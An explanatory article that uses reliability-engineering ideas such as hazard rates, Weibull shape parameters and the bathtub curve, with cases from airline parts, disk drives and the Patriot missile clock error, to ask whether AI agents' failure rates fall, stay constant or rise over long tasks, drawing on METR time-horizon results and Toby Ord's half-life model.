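# Does the failure rate of AI agents fall, stay constant or rise over long tasks?

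## What does it mean for a failure rate to fall, stay constant or rise?

Reliability engineering studies how long things work before they fail. The risk of failure usually changes with age. A water pump with a badly fitted seal may leak in its first week. A pump that gets through that week may run for years, until its bearings wear. Engineers describe this pattern using the failure rate, or hazard, and ask whether it falls, stays constant or rises as the product ages. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, traces the method to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives.

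Since 2025 several researchers have asked the same question about AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task on its own over many steps. Agents generally succeed less often at long tasks than at short ones. It is less clear whether an agent three hours into a task is more or less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. The answer affects whether people who run agents should screen runs early, when they should restart them, and how much they can infer about a week's work from an hour-long test.

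### Agents, runs and failures

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that passes the model's requests to tools such as a browser or a command line, returns the results, and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this program the harness in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and counts the model and harness together as the agent. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). Because a model's output varies, the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so even a single task has a probability of success.

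According to NIST, the engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure. Tests of agents mostly check the end state. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. By that standard, a mistake that the agent notices and repairs is not a failure. This fits engineering usage well enough, since NIST uses the word "hazard" only for the first failure of units that are not repaired. For an agent, the natural moment of failure is the first mistake from which the run never recovers.

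A fail grade at the end of a task does not show when the agent failed. Engineers have the same problem with units they inspect only occasionally, since they know only that a unit failed at some point between two inspections. An agent test graded only at the end is the extreme case because it has just one inspection.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

Hazard is the chance of failing in the next small interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of the interval. Suppose a factory puts 1,000 units into service, 200 are still working at the start of the thirteenth month, and 10 of those fail during the month. The hazard in that month is 10 out of 200, or 5% per month, because the 800 units that failed earlier are not counted. NIST compares the hazard to a car's speedometer reading, which gives the speed at this instant and may be different at the next.

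The survival curve, S(t), is the probability of reaching length t without failing. It starts at 1 and never rises. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from 0 to t. If the hazard is 0.1 per hour for three hours and 0.2 per hour for the next two, then H(5) = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

One formula ties the two together. Cut the length t into many short pieces. At hazard h, the chance of surviving a piece of width d is 1 − hd, which for a small d is very nearly exp(−hd). To survive the whole length a unit must survive every piece, so the chances multiply and the exponents add:

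S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The hazard at age t is h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the probability of having failed by age t and f(t) is the slope of F at t. *Hazard Function*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, notes that the whole distribution of failure times can be recovered from the hazard at every age.

In the example above, S(5) = exp(−0.7), or just under 50%. Survival reaches one half exactly when the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2, about 0.693, so we can infer little from a 50% success rate at one task length about whether the hazard fell, stayed constant or rose up to that point.

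### The constant hazard

Let the hazard be the same number λ at every age. Then H(t) = λt, and the survival curve is the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

If the failure rate λ is constant, the agent's chance of getting through a task without failing halves with every additional ln 2 / λ of task length, which is called the half-life. An agent with a constant failure rate of 0.173 per hour has a half-life of about four hours, so it gets through four hours half the time, eight hours a quarter of the time and twelve hours an eighth of the time.

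The exponential curve is memoryless. If a run has already lasted t hours, its chance of lasting another u hours is S(t + u) / S(t) = exp(−λu), which does not depend on t. A run that has gone well for ten hours is therefore exactly as likely to last another hour as one that started a minute ago, just as a radium atom has the same chance of decaying tomorrow however long it has existed.

The exponential is the only memoryless survival curve. Without memory, the chance of lasting two hours must be the chance of lasting one hour squared. For three hours it must be the cube, and for half an hour the square root. The value at one hour therefore fixes the value at every fraction of an hour, and because survival never goes up, those values fix the rest of the curve. The curve must be S(t) = S(1)^t, which is the exponential with λ = −ln S(1).

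In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a constant failure rate to explain why an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day project. Dividing the work differently doesn't change the total risk, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Ord adds that it would be surprising if a reasoning system's chance of failing in the next minute didn't depend on how long it had already worked. That would indeed be surprising, because after three hours one might expect an agent to have either learnt something about the problem or made a mess of its files.

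### The Weibull curve and its shape

To let the hazard change with age, engineers most often turn to a curve named after Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer who, as IEEE's *Weibull distribution* recounts, introduced it in a 1951 paper. It has one more parameter than the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis. Whatever the value of k, about 37% of units survive to t = s. The shape k decides how the hazard moves, which is easiest to see from the hazard itself:

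h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

When k is below 1, the exponent k − 1 is negative and the hazard falls with age. When k is 1, the exponent is zero, so the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential again. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with age. For example, when k is 2, the hazard is proportional to age, so a unit twice as old has twice the hazard.

NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with k = 1.5 and s = 8,000 hours of use. A typical owner runs the pump for 800 hours a year, so five years of use is 4,000 hours, or half of s. The cumulative hazard is then 0.5 to the power 1.5, or 0.354. The fraction of pumps that survive five years is exp(−0.354), or about 0.70, so about 30% fail in that time.

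The Weibull formula is unrealistic at age zero, where it makes the hazard infinite if k is below 1 and exactly zero if k is above 1, neither of which is true of real products. A fitted Weibull curve is therefore most trustworthy in the middle of the range where there are data. Predictions of very high reliability on very short tasks depend on the least trustworthy part of the curve.

### Three agents with the same success rate

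Three hypothetical agents each succeed on half of all 4-hour tasks, but have Weibull shape parameters of 0.6, 1 and 2. We use 0.6 because Weibull fits for agents have clustered around that value. Those fits led Ord to abandon his constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, though whether they describe what happens within a run is disputed.

All three agents have a cumulative hazard of ln 2 at hour 4. In a Weibull curve, doubling the length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^k, so at hour 8 it stands at 2^k × ln 2. Dividing survival at hour 8 by survival at hour 4 gives the chance of finishing the second half for a run that has finished the first:

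S(8) / S(4) = 2^−(2^k − 1)

For k = 0.6 this is about 70%. For k = 1 it is 50%, and for k = 2 it is 12.5%.

| | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per hour at hour 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hazard per hour at hour 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Hazard per hour at hour 8 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Success over 1 hour | 74% | 84% | 96% |
| Success over 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success over 8 hours | 35% | 25% | 6% |
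| Surviving to hour 8, given survival to hour 4 | 70% | 50% | 12.5% |

These agents would look identical in a test that used only 4-hour tasks. But if both are still running at hour 4 of an 8-hour task, the agent with k = 0.6 is more than five times as likely to finish as the agent with k = 2. An agent with a falling hazard isn't necessarily better, though. The agent with k = 0.6 fails about a quarter of its 1-hour tasks, compared with about one in twenty-five for the agent with k = 2. Ord likewise notes that if the 50% length is held fixed, a lower k helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones.

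The example also assumes that the first four hours of an 8-hour task are exactly as risky as a 4-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls this the prefix assumption. It is trivially true for a pump, because a pump must run for four years before it can run for eight. But an 8-hour programming job may be a different kind of job from a 4-hour one, even in the first minute.

### The bathtub curve and burn-in

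Over a product's whole life, the hazard can fall, stay constant and then rise, so its plot against age looks like a bathtub seen from the side. The hazard starts high and drops quickly, as with k below 1. This period, called infant mortality, usually lasts several weeks to a few months according to NIST, and IEEE's *Failure Rate* lists its causes as manufacturing defects, assembly errors and flaws in the material. The hazard then stays flat for a long time, with k at about 1, while failures come from outside stresses and accidents that have little to do with age. Most systems spend most of their lives in this period, according to NIST. During the final period, wear-out, fatigue and corrosion push the hazard up, and k is above 1.

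A single Weibull curve cannot be bathtub-shaped, because for any one value of k the hazard always falls, always rises or stays constant. Engineers therefore have to join several curves to model a bathtub. Finding out how many real machines follow the full bathtub curve requires failure data.

IEEE attributes the early drop in the failure rate to weak units leaving the population. The average risk among the survivors can fall without any unit becoming sturdier.

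Manufacturers use this in burn-in, which means running units before release so that those that would fail early fail in the factory. Burn-in helps only where the hazard falls. Going by the table, four hours of burn-in would raise a unit's chance of surviving the next four hours from 50% to 70% when k = 0.6. When k = 1, the chance would stay at 50% and the manufacturer would lose the units that broke. When k = 2, burn-in would lower the survivors' chance to 12.5%.

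### What is an agent's age?

So far "age" has meant hours, but for machines it often isn't obvious which hours to count. The fuel pumps age by hours of use, and the calendar matters only through how much people drive. For cracks in solder, NIST counts the cycles of heating and cooling before a joint fails. Medical statisticians face the same choice with people. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) describes an early comparison by Farewell and Cox, who modelled breast cancer by a woman's age and again by the years since her first child was born, and found that age gave the simpler account. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (Chalise and Chicken, 2015) analysed the same health data by patients' age and by time in the study, and found that the two scales could give different results.

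The length of an agent's task can be measured in at least five ways. The most common in research is human time, the time a skilled person would need for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) used it to define the 50% time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR keeps its results, gives this horizon as the point where a fitted curve of success against human time crosses 50%.

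The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. METR warns that a 2-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

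The other four clocks measure the run itself. The first counts steps, meaning the agent's turns or its tool calls. The second counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The third measures elapsed real time. Anthropic's sample test plans record turns, tool calls, tokens and delays separately for the same run. The fourth clock measures the time since a person or the harness last cleared the context, which is the text available to the model at each step.

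The right measure of time depends on what makes agents fail. If every action carries some chance of error, steps are the natural measure. If a long, cluttered context confuses the model, the number of tokens since the context was last cleared should matter most. For failures caused by expired passwords or server maintenance, the relevant measure is real time. Clearing the context resets only the token count, and it doesn't repair files the agent has already damaged. NIST similarly allows that repairing a machine may leave it as good as new, better or worse.

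The hazard per step can take several shapes. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models had to go about twenty simulated minutes without eating, and the hazard was the chance that a model that had held out so far would eat in a given minute. For GPT-4o-mini, it stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly gave in within the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B's hazard spiked early and rose again between minutes 14 and 19, which is roughly a bathtub shape. All four models are well behind the best models of 2026, and each "minute" is one turn of dialogue, so a late rise in this game isn't direct evidence about the risk per hour of human work.

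An agent's failure rate can be constant when measured per step but rise when measured per hour of work, where an hour of work is what a human would do in an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has about a 1.1% chance of making a fatal error at every step, so that its half-life is 64 steps. Suppose also that the task gets more intricate as it goes on, as when each repair to a program exposes another fault, and that the agent needs 4t² steps to do the first t hours of work. It then takes 4 steps to do the first hour of work, 28 to do the fourth and 60 to do the eighth. If it gets that far, its chance of failing is about 4% in the first hour of work, 26% in the fourth and 48% in the eighth.

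Measured in human time, this is exactly the agent with k = 2. It reaches hour 4 after 64 steps, with a 50% chance of success, and hour 8 after 256 steps, or four half-lives, with a 6.25% chance. In general, the hazard per human hour equals the hazard per step multiplied by the steps per human hour, and here only the steps per human hour grew. Nothing inside the agent wears out, though an engineer who looked at the human-time curve might suspect that something does. If the agent's replies also slowed down as the context filled, so that elapsed time grew with the square of the number of steps, the same runs would show a falling hazard per clock hour, with k = 0.5.

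### Longer tasks and riskier hours

A lower success rate on longer tasks is not evidence of wear-out, though people confuse it with a rising risk per hour. A hazard cannot be negative, so each extra hour can only lower the chance of getting through, whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. All three agents in the table did worse over eight hours than over four, including the one whose hazard was falling the whole time.

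The three cases differ in how much the success rate drops when a task doubles in length. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. A drop to 35% points to a falling failure rate, and a drop to 6% points to a rising one. This inference is sound if the longer task is just more of the same work.

In practice, the long and short tasks are different tasks. METR wants its tasks to be coherent pieces of work, so it does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. Hamilton (2026), who fitted Weibull curves to METR's results, cautions that task difficulty and human time are "basically the same thing" in the data. In other data, difficulty may not rise with human time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although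 price should roughly reflect engineer-hours. The METR note that reports this finding says the reason is unclear.

A steep drop in success between 4-hour and 8-hour tasks could mean that the agent becomes more error-prone as a run goes on, or that the 8-hour tasks are harder per hour from the start. Zhao notes that, without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 shows only that the agent's chance of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a task takes a human. To tell the two explanations apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested prefixes of the same task, so that only the length changes.

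## How well does the bathtub curve describe real machines and software?

Few products go through all three phases of the bathtub curve. Engineers who collected failure data on aircraft parts, disk drives and long-running programs found some failure rates that fell, some that rose and some that barely changed. Anyone who expects AI agents to show infant mortality or wear-out is reasoning by analogy with machines, so it helps to know how often machines behave this way and why.

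### What causes each phase

A part fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength. A chip with flawed wiring has little strength from the start, so ordinary use soon breaks it. A sound part fails only under unusual stress. For example, a jet engine's fan blades can withstand thousands of hours of normal running, but a collision with one goose may break them. Geese are as likely to hit a new engine as an old one, so these collisions add a constant amount to the hazard.

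In wear-out, a part's resistance to loads falls. Repeated loads crack a metal part, which then weakens faster. Corrosion also eats away at the metal. Eventually the part breaks under a load it used to carry easily.

These processes overlap, so the failure rate follows a bathtub curve only if the weak units fail well before the sound ones begin to wear out, and if owners keep the sound ones long enough for wear to show. A product with few weak units doesn't have a high failure rate early on, and if owners replace a product every three years, it may never reach the final rise.

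### How manufacturers use burn-in

A manufacturer burns in a batch of chips by running them in an oven at higher temperatures than normal, often at around 125 °C and at a raised voltage. The heat and voltage speed up the processes that turn a hidden flaw into a failure, so hours or days in the oven can expose flaws that would take months to cause a failure in normal use. The manufacturer then tests the chips and throws away the ones that failed.

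Burn-in became less common for mature parts as production improved. Suppose 2% of chips are weak. Burning in 10,000 chips can catch 200 weak ones. If better production cuts the weak share to 0.02%, burning in the same number catches only two, and handling the chips might damage more than that. Burn-in still makes sense for the most advanced chips, which have flaws in the silicon and tiny manufacturing variations that engineers cannot yet design out.

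Even where weak units exist, the hazard may not start at its highest point. In *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003) argue that a hazard that falls right from age zero is unlikely in practice, and they urge great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. For example, if even the worst solder joint in a batch needs a few hours of heating and cooling before it cracks, the hazard starts at zero and must rise before it can fall. An hour of burn-in would then remove no weak units, and they would reach customers an hour closer to failing.

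### Aircraft parts

In 1978 F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap reported how the hazard changed with age for components at United Airlines. They noted that people had once believed all equipment would eventually wear out. As Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* recounts, just 4% of the items they studied followed the bathtub curve, and 89% had no wear-out phase at all. Nowlan and Heap sorted the items into six patterns:

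| Pattern | How the hazard changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then constant or slowly rising, then rising steeply (the bathtub) | 4% |
| B | Constant or slowly rising, then rising steeply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then rising quickly to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant throughout | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

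Infant mortality was common, occurring in patterns A and F, which together made up 72% of items. A distinct wear-out phase was rare overall but typical of simple parts such as tyres, brake pads and the airframe.

Complex machines rarely have a wear-out age because they can fail in many ways. Failures from any one cause, such as a seized bearing in a generator, tend to cluster around a typical age, but that age differs from cause to cause, so the failures of the whole machine are spread out. United followed 50 newly installed jet engines, and 21 failed before 2,000 hours of operation. Those 21 failed at an average age of 861 hours, but the failures didn't cluster around that age.

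These findings undermined the practice of overhauling complex equipment on a fixed schedule. Scheduled overhauls often raised the overall failure rate because they put steadily running units through infant mortality again. The trade site Reliabilityweb credits these studies with the creation of reliability-centred maintenance, in which engineers choose each item's maintenance based on how it fails.

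The percentages don't apply directly to other machines. They are percentages of item types, so a type of tyre counts as much as a type of radio, however often each fails. Airlines also remove many parts from service at the first sign of damage, so the data can't show what the hazard of those parts would have been later.

### Disk drives

Disk drives are a better test of the curve in one respect, because data centres run thousands of similar units for years. Manufacturers have usually described a disk's reliability with a single number, the mean time to failure. A figure of 1,000,000 hours (about 114 years) means that about 0.88% of disks should fail each year, not that a disk will last 114 years. Applying that rate to every year of a disk's life assumes a constant hazard.

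*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared manufacturers' figures with replacement records for about 100,000 disks. On average, customers replaced about 3% of their disks each year. Two of the seven data sets covered enough time and similar enough disks to show the effect of age: a five-year log from a computing cluster with about 3,400 disks, and a three-year log of about 8,400 disks. Replacement rates rose steadily from the second year on, although the bathtub curve predicts that they should level off then. In the cluster's fourth and fifth years, the rates were 7 to 10 times what the manufacturer's figure implied.

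There was very little infant mortality. The disks in the cluster's file servers needed no replacements in their first year, and among the other disks any early excess of replacements ended within a month. But the logs probably leave out disks that failed at the factory or while engineers were testing the new system, so screening may have removed the weak disks before the records began. The logs also count replacements rather than failures, and one manufacturer told the researchers that it found nothing wrong with 43% of the disks that customers returned.

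The same cluster also showed a falling hazard when Schroeder and Gibson measured the time between successive disk replacements anywhere in the cluster. The best-fitting Weibull curve had a shape parameter of 0.71. Right after a replacement, the expected wait for the next one was about 4 days. After 10 days without a replacement, the expected wait was another 10 days, and after 20 days it was another 15.

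Both results can be true, because one measures time by each disk's age and the other by the time since the cluster's last replacement. Each disk became more likely to need replacing as it got older. But across the cluster, weeks with many replacements tended to follow one another, so the longer the cluster had gone without a replacement, the less likely one was to come soon. Frank Proschan had shown in 1963 that pooling machines with different constant hazards can also produce a falling hazard. A Weibull shape below 1 is therefore weak evidence that anything improves with age, unless we know which units went into the fit and how their time was measured.

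More recent data show a different pattern. *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, by the cloud storage provider Backblaze, compares three analyses of the drives in the company's data centres. In 2013, the annual failure rate peaked at 13.73%, for drives a little over three years old, and the curve looked roughly like a bathtub. In 2021, with about 207,000 drives, the rate peaked at 14.24%, for drives aged seven years and nine months. By mid-2025, with about 317,000 drives, the peak was only 4.25%, at an age of ten years and three months. The 2025 rate was about 1.3% in the first year and stayed fairly even for most of the drives' lives, then rose steeply at the end.

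The 2025 curve has a wear-out phase and a long flat middle, but almost no infant mortality. Backblaze concludes that drives are getting better and lasting longer, but warns that its own practices have also changed. Its early fleet consisted of consumer drives, many of which staff had removed from their casings by hand, with more chances of damage. The company now also retires some drives that still work well. Only the oldest models have ten years of data, so the two ends of the curve describe partly different drives.

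These results make it hard to choose a single failure curve for disk drives. The hazard rose from the second year in Schroeder and Gibson's disks but stayed nearly flat for years in Backblaze's 2025 fleet. Neither group had much infant mortality, although Nowlan and Heap had found that pattern (F) particularly common in electronic equipment.

### Software that degrades while it runs

A program's code doesn't wear out, and a bug stays in it until a programmer changes the code, but the program's state changes as it runs. That state includes the memory the program has claimed, the files it has open and the numbers it has stored.

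Suppose a server fails to release one megabyte of memory each time it handles a request. If it starts with 8,000 megabytes free, it will run out after 8,000 requests, whether they take a day or a month to arrive. The risk of this crash is zero for most of the run, then rises to near certainty. Engineers call this kind of gradual decline software aging. Castelli and colleagues (2001) list its typical causes, which include memory leaks, unreleased file locks, corrupted data, fragmented storage and accumulated rounding errors.

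The usual remedy is a restart. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. Their examples included a program that collected billing data for a telephone system. They recommended restarting a server that is meant to run forever when it is least busy, and periodically returning a long calculation to a saved checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint makes the calculation more likely to finish.

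Restarts take time, and Huang and colleagues derived the conditions under which they are worthwhile. The basic requirement is a rising failure rate, and *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* bases its case for preventive maintenance on one. A restart also helps only if it removes the cause of the rise. It frees leaked memory, but it does not repair bad data already written to disk.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

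On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to a timekeeping error that grew for as long as the system's computer stayed on.

The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted that count into seconds, using registers that could hold only 24 bits. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals, so the result was short by about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

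The radar used the predicted position to set its "range gate", the patch of sky in which it looked for the missile next. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so a small error in time put the gate in the wrong place. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
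| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials in the Army's Patriot office said that the system would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The clock error grew in proportion to uptime, but the risk of failure jumped after 20 hours. Until then, a Scud would have appeared further and further from the centre of the gate, which made tracking less reliable. After that it would have been outside the gate, and failure was close to certain. A Weibull curve would describe such a sudden change poorly. By GAO's figures, the battery had been unable to track a Scud for about 80 hours before the attack, but the fault did not show until a Scud arrived.

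The relevant age was the time since the last restart. The clocks in a new Patriot and a ten-year-old one would have drifted by the same amount in 20 hours, and restarting either system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set its clock back to zero.

The Army had the information it needed to act. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours, and by 16 February it had released corrected software. But officials assumed that nobody ran the system for that long, because its designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. They didn't use the data to work out when a battery would stop being effective. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

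### Why the shape has to be measured

The Patriot's risk rose because one number drifted. If occasional power surges had been the main danger instead, the same computer would have had a constant hazard, and regular restarts would not have helped. The shape of the hazard depends on what causes the failures, so we can't infer it just from knowing whether something is a machine or a program. Schroeder and Gibson reviewed earlier studies of the time between failures in computer systems and found four that reported a falling hazard, one a constant hazard and one a rising hazard.

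The bathtub curve therefore gives little reason to expect any particular shape for AI agents. Some agents may misread their instructions and fail in the first few minutes, which would make the hazard fall over time, as in infant mortality. Agents may also accumulate stale notes and half-finished files, which could make the hazard rise, as a memory leak does in a server. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to record when agents fail and specify how they measure time.

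## Do AI agents have a half-life?

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that every AI agent has a half-life. By February 2026 he no longer believed it, because a second analysis of the same METR test results had found a failure rate that falls as tasks get longer. The results fit a falling rate better than a constant one, but they are much less reliable for estimating how fast the rate falls or how agents perform on very short and very long tasks.

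### METR's tasks and its curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One 9-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

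METR timed skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of a single very slow attempt. METR had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. People often failed at the longer tasks, in HCAST and RE-Bench, where only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

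Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program graded every run as a pass or a fail. METR fitted a log-logistic curve to each agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness. On this curve, the horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). For p = 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/b), so an agent with b = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

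METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and sometimes passed the rest. So a 50% success rate at some length doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task of that length.

In the original results, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

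### The larger suite and the latest horizons

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only 5 of those 31 and uses estimates for the rest. The new tasks changed some results considerably. For example, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same.

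Two months later METR found a mistake in its fitting software. METR explained in a note that March that a setting had been making every curve's slope gentler, and that removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

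*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the best agents now pass most of the suite. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so for the strongest agents the curve at long task lengths is mostly extrapolated from the formula.

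Ord and the people who later tested his idea all worked with METR's older tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

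Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because agents were bad at reading the screen. So if an agent has a half-life, it differs for each kind of work.

### Ord's model, step by step

In METR's results, some agents can do an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one. Ord (2025) begins by asking why, if a 16-hour task is just two 8-hour tasks in a row.

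His answer is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent must succeed at all of them. Suppose that every subtask takes a person m minutes, that the agent has the same chance q of getting each one right, and that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. A task of length t contains t/m subtasks, so the chance of getting through all of them is

S(t) = q^(t/m) = exp(−λt), with λ = −ln(q)/m

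This is the exponential curve, with a constant hazard λ. For example, suppose each subtask takes a person 10 minutes and the agent gets 97% of them right. A 4-hour task has 24 subtasks, so the agent's chance of success is 0.97 to the power 24, or about 48%. An 8-hour task has 48 subtasks, which gives about 23%, the square of 48%. The agent's half-life is about 3 hours and 48 minutes. These times all measure how long a person would take, so λ is the chance of failing per minute of human work.

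The subtasks don't have to be equal, as long as each hour of human work carries the same total risk. Ord also has to assume that failures are final, and he took the exponential curve's good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

The original METR paper has some evidence on recovery. Its researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 runs, compared with 2 for o1. The o1 agent gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Since o1 was failing at harder tasks, the two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that agents were getting better at changing course. This wouldn't by itself refute the half-life, because better recovery could lower λ by the same factor at every task length and leave the curve exponential.

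A great attraction of the model is that one number fixes the whole curve. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. Writing T50 for the 50% horizon, T80 for the 80% horizon and so on:

- T80 is 0.322 × T50, or about a third. Three stretches of work at 80% each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.
- T90 is about 1/7 of T50.
- T99 is about 1/69 of T50.
- T99.9 is about 1/693 of T50.

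At least one copy of the paper gives 1/70 for both T99 and T99.9. The T99.9 value must be a mistake, because the formula gives about 1/700 and Ord says that each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

Ord combined these ratios with METR's seven-month doubling time to estimate how quickly agents will become more reliable at a given task. If agents can do a task 50% of the time today, they should manage it 80% of the time in about a year, 99% in about four years and 99.9% in about six.

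### How strong was the evidence for a constant rate?

In the early version of METR's results that Ord used, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25, whereas a constant hazard would give 0.322. Ord thought the two ratios were close enough, given how noisy the data were.

He also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. Judging by eye, he found that they fitted some agents better than METR's curves and others worse, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one parameter instead of two, but he didn't claim that agents have a precisely constant failure rate. He called for a formal statistical test and suggested that the model could in any case serve as a baseline for measuring departures from a constant rate.

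Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.322 may have come from the curve fitting. METR read both horizons off the same fitted curve and didn't observe the 15 minutes directly. METR warns in its note on limitations that the two horizons aren't independent, because the curve has only two parameters. An agent that does better on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. The mistake in the fitting software had also lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

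Still, a constant hazard makes the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon for every agent, and METR had always found a larger gap, with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio T80/T50 is 0.322^(1/k). An 80% horizon that is four times shorter, which is the ratio of 0.25 that Ord was working from, corresponds to k = 0.82, and one that is six times shorter corresponds to k = 0.63. Both values are below 1, which suggests that the hazard falls as the task goes on.

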